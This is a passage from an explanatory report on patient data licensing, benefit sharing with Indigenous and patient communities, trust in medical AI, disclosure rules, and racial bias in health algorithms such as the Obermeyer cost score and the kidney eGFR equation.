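In the two years to June 2020, Mayo made deals with 16 technology companies. These had produced less than $5 million, compared with Mayo's annual revenue of $13 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Mayo Clinic manages patient data privacy, consent in licensing deals*. Passing on the whole $5 million would have given patients less than $1.80 for each of the 2.8 million electrocardiograms. A stake in a start-up can become worth far more, but at this scale paying patients individually would probably achieve little, and a pooled fund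 for something like free heart screening would probably be more useful.

Mayo responded to concerns about the deals by creating a patient advisory committee to assess them. It also began reviewing its consent process and considering when to let patients opt out. A committee like this could ask for a share on patients' behalf if it saw the terms before Mayo signed.

The data business has grown since then. Outside developers can now use records from Mercy, another big hospital system, through a platform that Mayo Clinic runs. In June 2026, Mayo and Microsoft announced plans for an advanced health model that they expect to support earlier and more accurate diagnosis (Olsen, 2026, *Mayo's latest AI bet*). In September, Mayo and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher announced a company called Precure, which will produce molecular data on large populations for developers of tests and treatments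 (Taylor, 2026, *Mayo Clinic, Thermo Fisher partner to create biomedical database*). Better diagnosis would help patients everywhere, including many whose records Mayo never used, but Mayo and Microsoft have not yet delivered it.

Patients whose records are used face risks in the meantime. In July 2026 Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director at Mayo, sued Mayo, alleging that it retaliated against her after she raised concerns about AI. She alleges that Mayo had not properly reviewed some of its methods for removing identifying details from records, and that a supervisor resisted a new review because it would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. Mayo says it respects patients' privacy and follows the law, but does not comment on lawsuits, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026).

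American patients have little bargaining power. Hospitals often sell records after removing the identifying details, according to the American Medical Association's *Research Handling of De-Identified Patient Data* (2024). A Chicago patient sued after his hospital shared records with Google to build predictive models, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2023. As Anandan recounts, the court found that the hospital owned the records, that the patient had acknowledged they could be used for research without compensation, and that he could not base a claim solely on the defendant's gain.

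The association's ethics council considered an argument for sharing records without paying anyone. Doctors treat today's patients better because they learned from earlier ones, so today's patients have a responsibility to let their own records help future patients. On this view, clinical data are a public good, and buyers would have to protect patients as a doctor must. The argument is weaker when companies buy hospital data to improve their marketing or to resell it, as they often do, because patients have little duty to help with that.

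### Indigenous data governance

Indigenous peoples have gone further than most patients in claiming control of their data. Many scientists follow the FAIR principles, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable alongside other data) and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that the FAIR principles promote sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. For example, a dataset on suicides in one tribe could meet every FAIR requirement and bring the tribe only stigma.

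Carroll and colleagues (2020) describe the alternative, known as CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain, as peoples, from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** They should decide how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** Anyone who uses the data should be able to show how the work supports the people it describes.
- **Ethics:** Those people's rights and well-being should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

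CARE treats control and benefit as connected. A people that holds its own data can refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one. Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist at Arizona State University, puts this into practice by running a non-profit genetic repository for Indigenous people.

The principles have no legal force of their own, so they work best where a tribal government already has the power to approve research. For other settings, participants in Beans and colleagues' workshop cited solidarity as the reason for tribes to review research on their citizens, and suggested changes to tribal, university and national policy. When hospital records do not show tribal citizenship, a developer also cannot tell which nations to share the benefits with.

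### Agreements since 2025

In January 2025 Variant Bio announced a $50 million collaboration that uses data from Indigenous populations with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs. A year later it announced another with Boehringer Ingelheim on heart and kidney disease. The company combines genetics with machine learning to find drug targets (Variant Bio, 2026), so these deals come close to benefit sharing for AI training data.

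Variant Bio's *Benefit-Sharing Pledge*, updated in September 2024, commits the company to three kinds of payment to non-profit or government organisations that serve the communities. The company gives 10% of each study's budget, up to $100,000, after collecting the samples, and 4% of its net revenue every year. If another company buys it or it lists on a stock exchange, it makes a final payment equal to 4% of its shares and the annual payments end. The payments in New Zealand came from study budgets. The revenue payment for 2025, the first year of the Novo Nordisk deal, was due in the first half of 2026.

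What communities receive depends on the definitions as well as the percentages. Net revenue excludes money that a partner pays for research. If all $50 million counted, the communities' 4% would be $2 million, or about $220,000 for each of the nine countries and territories involved. If $40 million of it paid for research, they would share $400,000. The promise of affordable medicines does not cover drugs that a partner develops in its own programme, even if Variant Bio helped.

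A population also loses its long-term share if more than a fifth of its samples become unusable, for example because people withdraw consent. One person's withdrawal could therefore contribute to their neighbours losing a clinic grant, which puts pressure on people to stay when the choice is supposed to be free.

Stephane Castel, who co-founded the company, explained its interest in neglected populations by asking, "What's the value of sequencing the 500 001st British person?" People missing from existing databases can refuse to provide genetic data that a drug company cannot get elsewhere. Hospital patients have much less leverage, because the hospital already holds their records.

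Without such leverage, voluntary sharing has done badly. The United Nations' Cali Fund asks companies, including technology companies, to contribute part of what they earn from genetic data on plants, animals and other living things. Half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to Carbon Brief. By October 2026 the fund had received $6,000, against an expected $1 billion a year. Anandan concludes that benefit sharing fails when it "asks politely", and he fears health law will repeat the mistake with patient records. The rooibos levy supports his conclusion, since the industry agreed to it under a law that required sharing. In Europe, by contrast, companies will be able to get permits from 2029 to train models on health records at what he describes as cost price, which leaves no surplus to share.

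### Can a deal help both sides and still exploit one?

Suppose a motorist is stuck in a snowstorm, and the only tow-truck driver for miles charges ten times the normal price. The motorist pays to avoid a night in the car. Both are better off than they would have been without the tow, but many people would still say the driver exploited the motorist.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the American philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even when both benefit. Fairness therefore depends partly on how they divide the gain. His standard for a fair division was roughly the price that informed people would agree on in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's desperation.

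Hoodia fits his description. The San received money they would not otherwise have had, and Chennells reported that they were happy with the arrangement. But a 2006 report on benefit sharing in Africa called the benefits tiny, and the San negotiated only when the CSIR already held the patent. Wertheimer's standard is harder to apply to hospital records, because patients do not sell them in an open market. If they did, one ordinary record might sell for almost nothing, and a token payment would count as fair.

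Wertheimer also saw a difficulty in his own position. If the driver may stay at home, and that leaves the motorist worse off than an overpriced tow would, it is hard to explain how the tow could be morally worse. Philosophers call the view that it cannot be worse the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer still thought that a mutually beneficial deal could be wrong, but he was reluctant to let outsiders forbid one that both sides wanted, because a ban might leave the weaker side with nothing. He applied this reasoning to medical research in poor countries.

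Some critics think he focused too much on price. Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), argued that exploitation is wrong because it fails to respect the other person, for example by profiting from an injustice they have suffered. Paying a market price does not remove that wrong, and the price may reflect the injustice. Jeremy Snyder, in *Needs Exploitation* (2008), argued that a general duty to help people becomes more specific once we enter a relationship with them. A company that depends on a community's data would then owe that community more than a company that never visited, which would answer the nonworseness claim.

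A ban on unfair terms can improve a deal without ending it if the stronger side would still profit. Rooibos processors, for example, accepted the levy and stayed in business. Whether an AI developer would do the same depends on how much it needs the community's data. A demand it would accept from a rare population might drive it away from a more common one.

Wertheimer's caution does little to justify deals like Mayo's. It applies to agreements that both sides choose, and the patients did not know their electrocardiograms were part of the deal. A hospital also already owes its patients care, unlike a driver who could have stayed at home. The caution is more relevant when a tribal council or patient registry negotiates with full information. An outsider who urges such a group to reject a modest offer should have good reason to expect a better one.

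### When everyone gains and the gap grows

Even a fair deal between a developer and each community can leave one community further behind another. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 10% of patients who have it in group A and 20% in group B. A developer can build either of two hypothetical tools:

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
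| Tool 1 | 4% | 16% | 12 points | 4 |
| Tool 2 | 7% | 14% | 7 points | 2 |

For every 1,000 sick people in each group, Tool 1 finds 60 more cases in A and 40 more in B. Both groups gain, but the gap in detection rates grows from 10 to 12 percentage points, and B's patients go from twice to four times as likely as A's to have a missed diagnosis. If the only alternative is no tool, B's representatives should probably accept it, since refusing would leave those 40 people undiagnosed. A generous share of the developer's income would not change the gap in detection.

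Tool 2 also benefits both groups, so mutual benefit cannot settle the choice between it and Tool 1. It finds 20 more cases in B than Tool 1 does but 30 fewer in A, so it finds fewer overall if the groups are the same size. If A is nine times as large, choosing Tool 2 means missing 270 more people in A to find 20 more in B. People who care most about the total number of cases found will prefer Tool 1, and people who care most about the worse-off group will prefer Tool 2.

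Were and colleagues recommend consensus when groups' interests conflict. Here group A's representatives would favour Tool 1 and group B's would favour Tool 2. If both held out, there would be no tool, which would be worse for everyone.

The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions, as they did with the Los Angeles housing questionnaire. The final version missed far fewer vulnerable Black and Latino clients than the nine-question version. The gap between the two groups' error rates shrank from 2.7 points to 0.5, while the ratio of the Black rate to the Latino rate rose from about 1.8 to 3.5. Few Black clients would prefer the old version because its ratio was lower. A developer can make the same tool look fairer or less fair by publishing only one of these figures, so communities should ask for each group's error rate before and after a revision.

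## Does engagement build trust, before and after deployment?

Patients can ask for a tool's error rates, but few can check the figures, so they have to decide whether to rely on the people who publish them. Were and colleagues expect engagement to make patients more willing to rely on those people. Clark, Kim and Macaskill (2026), in *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS?*, have a similar hope for Britain and propose six steps to building trust. Whether patients should trust a tool is a separate question, which depends on how well the tool works and how honestly the hospital runs it.

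### Trust and deserving it

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 radio lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who do not, so more trust is the wrong goal. The men at Tuskegee trusted researchers who were deceiving them. A campaign that raised trust in the Public Health Service in Macon County in 1950 might have succeeded and left the men worse off.

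O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability in a particular task. A patient might sensibly rely on a hospital to set a broken leg but not to negotiate with a technology company over patients' records. An institution can't make people trust it, but it can give them evidence to judge it by and make itself vulnerable to them. In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, O'Neill says she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. A hospital could similarly let patients switch off a tool that fails them.

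*The Principles of Trustworthiness*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, turns a similar idea into ten principles. They are based partly on what 30 community members from across the US said about trust, Covid-19 and clinical trials. The first is "The community is already educated; that's why it doesn't trust you." On this view, mistrust is a reasonable response to real injustice, and teaching people more will not remove it. Under other principles, organisations should disclose their funding and limitations, seek opinions beyond a board of self-appointed leaders, and stay involved after a project ends.

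These principles require the organisation to change, which fits O'Neill's argument, but they are not evidence that following them increases trust. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for the work, and the AAMC suggests using its toolkit to build confidence in vaccines. Building that confidence is a good cause if the vaccines work, but an organisation with something to promote may lose interest in being trustworthy once people have accepted the product.

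Patients can trust a health AI tool too much or too little. A patient who trusts a poor sepsis alert may not speak up when staff overlook her symptoms. Patients may also refuse early treatment because they distrust the alert that prompted it, even when the alert is good. Good engagement should bring patients' trust closer to how reliable the tool is, which sometimes means lowering it.

### What surveys by racial group have asked

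Surveys that examine race have used questions too different to combine into a ranking of who trusts medical AI most. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI. After weighting to match the US population, 47% chose AI. Black respondents had 27% lower odds of choosing it than white respondents, while Native American respondents had 37% higher odds. If 47% of white respondents had chosen AI, about 39% of Black respondents and 55% of Native American respondents would have done so at those odds.

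Robertson and colleagues also randomly varied what the patient's family doctor said. More people chose AI when the doctor said the AI had proved more accurate than specialists, presented it as the established choice, or promised that trained counsellors would listen to patients. An assurance that the clinic avoided racial or financial bias made no clear difference. Patients may reasonably discount a promise made without evidence. Attitudes may have changed since the study, because many people have now used AI chatbots.

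Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, asked about patients' data instead. They recruited people through an academic medical centre and a research database, and 199 completed the survey:

- 70% trusted the health system to handle their medical information respectfully.
- 64% felt comfortable with AI developers using that information to build tools.
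- 91% wanted to know if this happened.
- 83% thought they should receive compensation for it.

At least 11 people trusted the system with their information but did not feel comfortable with this use of it, so trust in a hospital does not always extend to its AI projects. The survey had no white comparison group, so it cannot show whether minority patients are warier than others. It also provides little evidence about Latinx and Indigenous people, though its title names both groups, because only nine respondents were Latinx and four were Indigenous, compared with 102 Black and 57 Asian respondents. About 74% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half were under 35.

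Trust in the health system varied with income, and Rinderknecht and colleagues describe poorer respondents as less trusting. That result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance. They recommend teaching patients more about AI so that their consent is informed. This is sensible, since about a quarter of respondents did not understand how AI could be used in health care, but people who learn more may find better reasons to refuse.

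Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi's June 2026 survey, the most recent in the US with results by race, asked people how much say they felt they had over AI in their care. White respondents were the most likely to feel they had little or none. This does not contradict Robertson and colleagues, because people's sense of control over a technology need not match their willingness to use it.

British surveys are larger but provide less information about race. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises Britain's medicines regulator, drew on a 2025 survey of 8,000 people and a December 2025 survey of 2,214 adults. The Commission describes differences by age, gender, income and education, but not by ethnicity. People were most comfortable with AI doing administrative work and least comfortable with AI deciding which patients to see first. Removing human oversight made every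 use less acceptable. People trusted health advice from general chatbots less than advice from traditional sources, but their trust rose significantly when the AI was provided through the NHS or a health professional.

That last result suggests that people judge an AI tool partly by the institution behind it. The NHS's reputation can help people trust a tool, but a bad tool could also damage that reputation.

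### Changing minds or removing obstacles

The best-known estimate of the harm that lost trust can do comes from *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), by the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker. They studied what happened after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. They expected the news to affect Black men more than Black women or white people, and to have a larger effect on Black men who lived closer to Macon County, so they compared these groups before and after 1972 at different distances from the county.

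After the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, older Black men who lived closer to its victims mistrusted doctors more, saw them less often and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the life expectancy gap between Black and white men in 1980.

The estimate assumes that nothing else in those years affected Black men near Macon County differently. A telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore, reported by Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist in 2005, gives another reason for caution about the cause. Black respondents mistrusted medical care more than white respondents did, but people who knew about Tuskegee trusted it no less than people who hadn't heard of it. Both findings could be true, since the news may have had its largest effect in the 1970s and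 in the South, while later mistrust may have come from people's own experiences of care.

If Alsan and Wanamaker are right, Black men's mistrust after the Tuskegee study became public was justified and still harmed them. The study had been running for 40 years by then, and the Public Health Service behaved no worse in 1973 than in 1971. The news gave people a more accurate view of the government's researchers, but it also seems to have kept men away from doctors who could have helped them.

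Better evidence can win back some confidence. In *Representation and Extrapolation*, Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) showed doctors and patients descriptions of new drugs and randomly varied how many Black patients were in the trials. Doctors who treated Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug if its trial was more representative. Black patients were also more likely to believe that such a drug would work for them as described, which narrowed the gap between their beliefs and white patients'.

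The finding comes from a survey, and people may behave differently with a real prescription, but it suggests a way to earn trust in AI. A developer could test a tool on enough Black patients to be confident in the result, and then publish the result. Community meetings can help patients demand such tests but cannot replace them.

People may also join a study because taking part has become easier, without trusting researchers any more than before. *Fact or Myth?* (2025) describes how a hospital serving mainly Black patients recruited people for a study of a blood test for early bowel cancer. Staff of the same race as the patients approached people having routine screening colonoscopies and fitted consent and study procedures around their appointments. Of 509 eligible people, 247 (49%) enrolled, and 89% of those who enrolled were Black.

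Recruitment was high compared with other hospitals in the study, which is good evidence against the belief that Black patients do not want to join research, but it doesn't show why they joined. The hospital changed both the staff and the timing, so either could explain the result. People who turn up for a colonoscopy also already trust the hospital to some extent. The study reports who enrolled, but people can join because it takes only ten extra minutes, without trusting researchers any more than before.

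In an earlier experiment, *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) isolated the effect of a doctor's race by randomly assigning Black men in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black male doctors. Both groups were offered the same preventive services, such as screening tests, and chose a similar number before meeting their doctor. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were much more likely to choose every service, especially the invasive ones.

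A hospital could make an AI tool easier to reach or discuss it with patients, but these solve different problems. If patients skip an AI eye scan because it means another bus journey, moving the scanner to their usual clinic would help more than a discussion about algorithms. The move would not help much with patients who skip the scan because they think nobody tested it on people like them.

### Trust before and after engagement

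None of the engagement projects described in earlier sections reports measuring trust in an AI tool before and after engagement. The Michigan researchers surveyed people before and after the deliberations to measure learning, not trust, and the Peel vote recorded only that participants valued trust.

Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, write that designing tools with communities promotes trust. Their main example is FAITH!, a programme that worked with Black churches in Minnesota to create a mobile health tool for reducing the risk of heart disease. They credit it with better heart health, better digital skills and more participation in research. Trust may have contributed to these results, but the paper does not list it as an outcome.

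Evidence about health data is more directly relevant. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran two citizens' juries in England on who should have access to patient records for research. Jurors gave their views before and after three days of evidence and discussion. Of 34 jurors, 17 became more willing to support wider sharing for public benefit, and two moved towards more control for patients. Deliberation can therefore change people's minds about data, at least while they are taking part. But the jurors were considering a policy question, not whether to trust a particular hospital or company.

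Even a successful panel reaches few people directly. A panel of 24 at a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year has one member for every 1,250 admissions. The panel can raise other patients' trust in the hospital only if they hear about it, and few of the people the emergency trials tried to reach online looked at the details.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Suppose 20 hospitals were about to install the same sepsis alert. All could survey their patients, and ten chosen at random could then set up a patient panel with a vote on the alert's threshold. A second survey six months later would show whether trust had changed more at those ten. The surveys should also cover what patients know, such as whether they realise that the alert misses four cases in ten. If trust rose but knowledge did not, the panels might only have improved the hospitals' image.

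### Telling patients that a hospital uses AI

In *Race in the Machine*, Khiara Bridges (2024), a law professor at Berkeley, argues that doctors seeking consent should tell all patients when AI has influenced their care, and explain how racial disparities may have affected its accuracy. She thinks this is especially important for patients of colour. AI tools learn from a long record of worse care and worse health among people of colour in the US, so she expects the tools to give these patients inferior care. Many may not want such tools, given how much reason they have to mistrust medicine.

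She also has a political aim. She thinks telling patients about inequality could lead them to organise against it, and that it may not be fixed until they do. She accepts that her argument applies far beyond AI. A doctor who must disclose a biased algorithm should arguably also mention that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a fingertip, work less well on darker skin.

Bridges reports that many doctors, hospital executives and developers see little value in talking to patients about the AI used in their care, and worry that doing so would distract patients or undermine their trust. At one large health system in Minnesota, an AI model informed discharge plans for tens of thousands of patients, few if any of whom knew.

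In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice under different labels. Readers rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label named AI, or a doctor working with AI, than when it named only a doctor. Telling patients that AI was involved could therefore reduce their trust in good advice as well as bad.

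This is a poor reason not to tell patients. If patients trust a decision only because they do not know how their doctor made it, they have had no chance to judge whether it deserves their trust. Patients who find out later may also feel deceived, as many did after the Royal Free shared their records.

But a general warning that AI may be biased can mislead patients too. Wong and colleagues found no unexplained racial gaps in the sepsis model. A Black patient who heard only that the model probably reflected centuries of unequal treatment might turn down a useful alert. It would help her more to be told briefly what the tool does, how often it is wrong, and whether anyone has checked it on patients like her.

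Disclosure also has to suit the setting. Epic's model rescores patients too often for staff to ask for consent each time, and some patients are too ill to discuss it. A practical approach would be to notify patients at admission and talk with them when an alert changes their treatment.

The law requires disclosure of AI use in only some cases. Since 2025, for example, California has required hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI writes a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The rule does not cover a sepsis score, which affects treatment without producing a message to the patient.

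### After the tool is switched on

A hospital that publishes a tool's results for each racial group gives patients evidence they can use, but small patient numbers limit what one hospital can show. If a hospital treats 40 sepsis patients from one group in a year and its alert catches 24 of them (60%), the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Pooling figures from 25 similar hospitals would shrink the margin to about three points. Even an honest hospital may therefore be unable to tell these patients whether the tool works for them unless it pools its results with others.

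Complaints can reveal problems that statistics miss, particularly errors in the data. In *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals*, a Black woman with a PhD describes discovering that her health records listed her as having less than a high school diploma. A model could learn from thousands of such errors, and the patients themselves are best placed to notice them.

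Complaints are a poor way to find mistakes that nobody notices. If a tool fails to alert staff about a patient, she has no reason to blame the software, and her family may assume that the illness moved fast. Participants in one of the National Commission's roundtables pointed out that even when patients suspect AI, it can be hard to prove that it caused the harm. Hospitals therefore have to look for missed cases themselves, by comparing the tool's scores with what later happened to patients. Kulkarni and Visweswaran recommend regular audits of this kind for each demographic group, with a named person or body responsible for acting on the results.

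*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, cites a call for audits for racial bias and for Black researchers and community members to take a meaningful part throughout development. Community members could also sit on the committee that receives these audits. This is more useful if they see the figures for each group before the meeting and can ask for more. Otherwise they can do little more than approve what the staff present.

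The power to halt a tool is the closest equivalent to O'Neill's sock shop, because the hospital would accept a real loss if it failed its patients. The committee would need to decide in advance what would trigger a halt, or each case could turn into an argument with the people who bought the tool. A halt can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. If an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases overall but 45% in one group, switching it off would take help away from the patients in that group whose sepsis it catches. Extra nurse checks for that group might serve them better while the developer works on the fault.

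### The British proposals of 2026

The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, a year after the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set it up. It wants new models to start under close supervision and receive fuller approval as evidence builds that they work well, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Regulators would monitor each device for as long as it is in use. The public could look up a device's safety information, including incidents in which it caused harm, and patients could expect to be told about AI used in their care.

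HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade press account, reports that the Commission treats health equity as part of safety and performance, so worse results for one group would be a safety matter. The Commission wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard, and it recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices. Manufacturers that broke the law could face fines.

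Under the present rules, manufacturers can place many AI products in the lowest-risk class themselves, and the National Commission thinks some of these need more oversight. Software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not regulated as a medical device, although patients may encounter it more often than any other kind of AI. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is already studying its use in hospitals, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). HSSIB also wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns and influence how AI is governed.

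The MHRA says that more than 12,000 people contributed evidence. Most of them probably answered a questionnaire, since the Commission's three main surveys had 12,241 respondents. Only 78 members of the public discussed the subject at workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshop participants largely supported AI if it was accurate and people oversaw it, and that they thought it should not lead to worse care for any group. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* added the views of young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities, whom standard exercises often miss.

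The same week, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published its own paper after a July roundtable. Its *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for involving diverse communities early, partly to build trust. The Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI, according to Bone's *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (2026).

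In the NHS, much currently depends on local decisions. In January 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the government had not centrally assessed how the growth of AI in the NHS affects equality, and that hospital trusts were free to choose their own tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hospitals could therefore differ widely in how they involve patients, from giving them a seat on the AI committee to never telling them that the hospital uses AI.

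Neither set of proposals is binding. The government still has to respond to the Commission (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). That response will test the government's trustworthiness in O'Neill's sense, because thousands of people have now said what they want and can compare it with what they get.

### Narrower rules in the United States

In December 2025, by contrast, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping requirements that makers of certified health record software give hospitals information about predictive tools, including how developers had checked their accuracy and fairness. The requirements were part of a federal rule known as HTI-1, finalised in December 2023. A hospital that cannot get this information from a vendor has little to pass on to its patients.

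As federal requirements narrow, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) urges hospital leaders to set up oversight before deploying an AI tool, demand openness from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. Runquist thinks these leaders have the most direct influence on whether AI widens disparities, because they decide which tools to buy and keep. The article includes a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and model contract clauses that hospitals could use to require some of what the government may stop requiring.

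Contract terms depend on bargaining power. A chain of 50 hospitals can refuse to sign until a vendor discloses its results by race, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard terms. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for those that mainly treat poor or uninsured patients. Runquist also warns that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so a hospital that mainly serves Native American or Asian patients has less research to draw on when deciding what to demand.

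## Does engagement reduce unequal risk to racial groups?

The strongest claim for community engagement is that it protects groups whom health AI would otherwise serve badly. Were and colleagues expect it to "reduce disproportionate risks for particular racial groups" both while a model is being developed and after hospitals start using it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by comparing a health AI tool built with engagement to a similar one built without it. The evidence covers parts of the process, two cases in which experts corrected a biased formula, and trials of health programmes that did not involve AI.

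Some researchers who favour engagement are open about this gap. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* calls engagement a "proposed strategy" for reducing bias. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, which describes work with patients in a poor part of London, acknowledges that public involvement is assumed to lead to fairer results, and that there are few worked examples in health care.

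### What would have to happen

For engagement to reduce unequal harm, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Developers involve people from the group at risk.
2. Those people raise a problem that the developers had missed or ignored.
3. The developers change the tool.
4. Clinicians use the changed tool and act on what it tells them.
5. The group suffers less harm, and the gap between it and other groups shrinks.

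Projects that involve people can fail at any of the four later steps. If half got through each step, only about 6% would end with less harm (0.5⁴). Even if 90% got through each step, about a third would fail.

A statistician who audits a model by comparing its errors across racial groups may find the same problem a patient would have raised, or one that no patient could have seen. To reduce unequal risk more than an audit alone would, engagement has to reveal problems the audit would miss, reveal them earlier, or make developers more willing to act on them.

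Community involvement is rare, and the research on it was not designed to test whether it reduces unequal risk to racial groups. Only one study in the review by Loftus and colleagues, on child abuse, involved community stakeholders. It reported no experiments on design or usability, so it is unclear what their involvement added.

There is better evidence that people raise problems when developers ask, as the Black adults in Google's workshops did. They had reason to worry about bias, since 67% of the papers in one review that Parker and colleagues cite found racial bias in machine learning for health. But the workshops covered health AI in general, so they could not show whether developers would act on such worries.

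The Los Angeles housing questionnaire is the clearest case of advisers changing a model. It also comes closest to the missing comparison, because the researchers had versions from before and after the advisers objected. But the later version was also longer, and the researchers measured its errors on stored data. In health care, consultation has more often changed the communication than the product, as in the emergency trials.

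There is little evidence about the last two steps in projects that involved communities. However, AI can improve access for a disadvantaged group. Parker and colleagues cite research at Johns Hopkins Medicine in which clinics that used AI to screen for diabetic eye disease had higher annual screening rates among Black patients than clinics that did not. Because the research compared clinics with and without the AI, it does not show whether involving communities in its design would matter.

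### The score that predicted cost

Researchers can find and largely correct a serious racial bias without involving a community, as they did with software that selected patients for extra help by predicting their health costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

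The hospital's system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software did not use race, so deleting race from the data could not have solved the problem.

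The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
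| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but can also predict the others to some extent. Choosing between them means deciding what the extra help is for, and patients can contribute to that decision as well as data scientists can. A patient panel might have preferred the model that predicts illness, but the developers would first have had to realise that the choice mattered.

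Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes this as work by the researchers and the company, and mentions no role for patients or community organisations.

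The 84% comes from recalculating scores on existing records, so it does not show that more Black patients got a nurse. The researchers hoped that the company would include an improved version in a later release. Even then, doctors would still have decided whether to enrol many of the people the software flagged.

Those doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates it actually used, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band. A panel that persuaded a hospital to rely more on its doctors' judgement would therefore have achieved much less than one that persuaded the developer to change what the algorithm predicted.

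### Race in the kidney equation

Patients did have some part in changing another biased calculation, a formula doctors used for decades to estimate how well a person's kidneys work. It has a few inputs and is not an AI system, but researchers fitted it to patients' data in much the same way.

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Measuring kidney function directly is slow and expensive, so doctors usually measure creatinine in the blood and calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A low eGFR means the kidneys are filtering poorly.

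Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the race term to a 1999 equation based on data from 1,628 patients. Black patients' kidneys filtered better on average than those of white patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation's developers multiplied every Black patient's estimate by 1.21. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour. The developers suggested that the difference arose because Black people have more muscle, but Mohottige and colleagues think the studies cited for this were badly flawed. A 2009 equation reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

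The 2009 multiplier of 1.159 could delay a Black patient's transplant. In the United States, kidney patients who are not yet on dialysis (treatment in which a machine cleans the blood) start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. With the multiplier, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the formula would have given 17.3 without it (20 ÷ 1.159). A white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood results would already have been building up waiting time.

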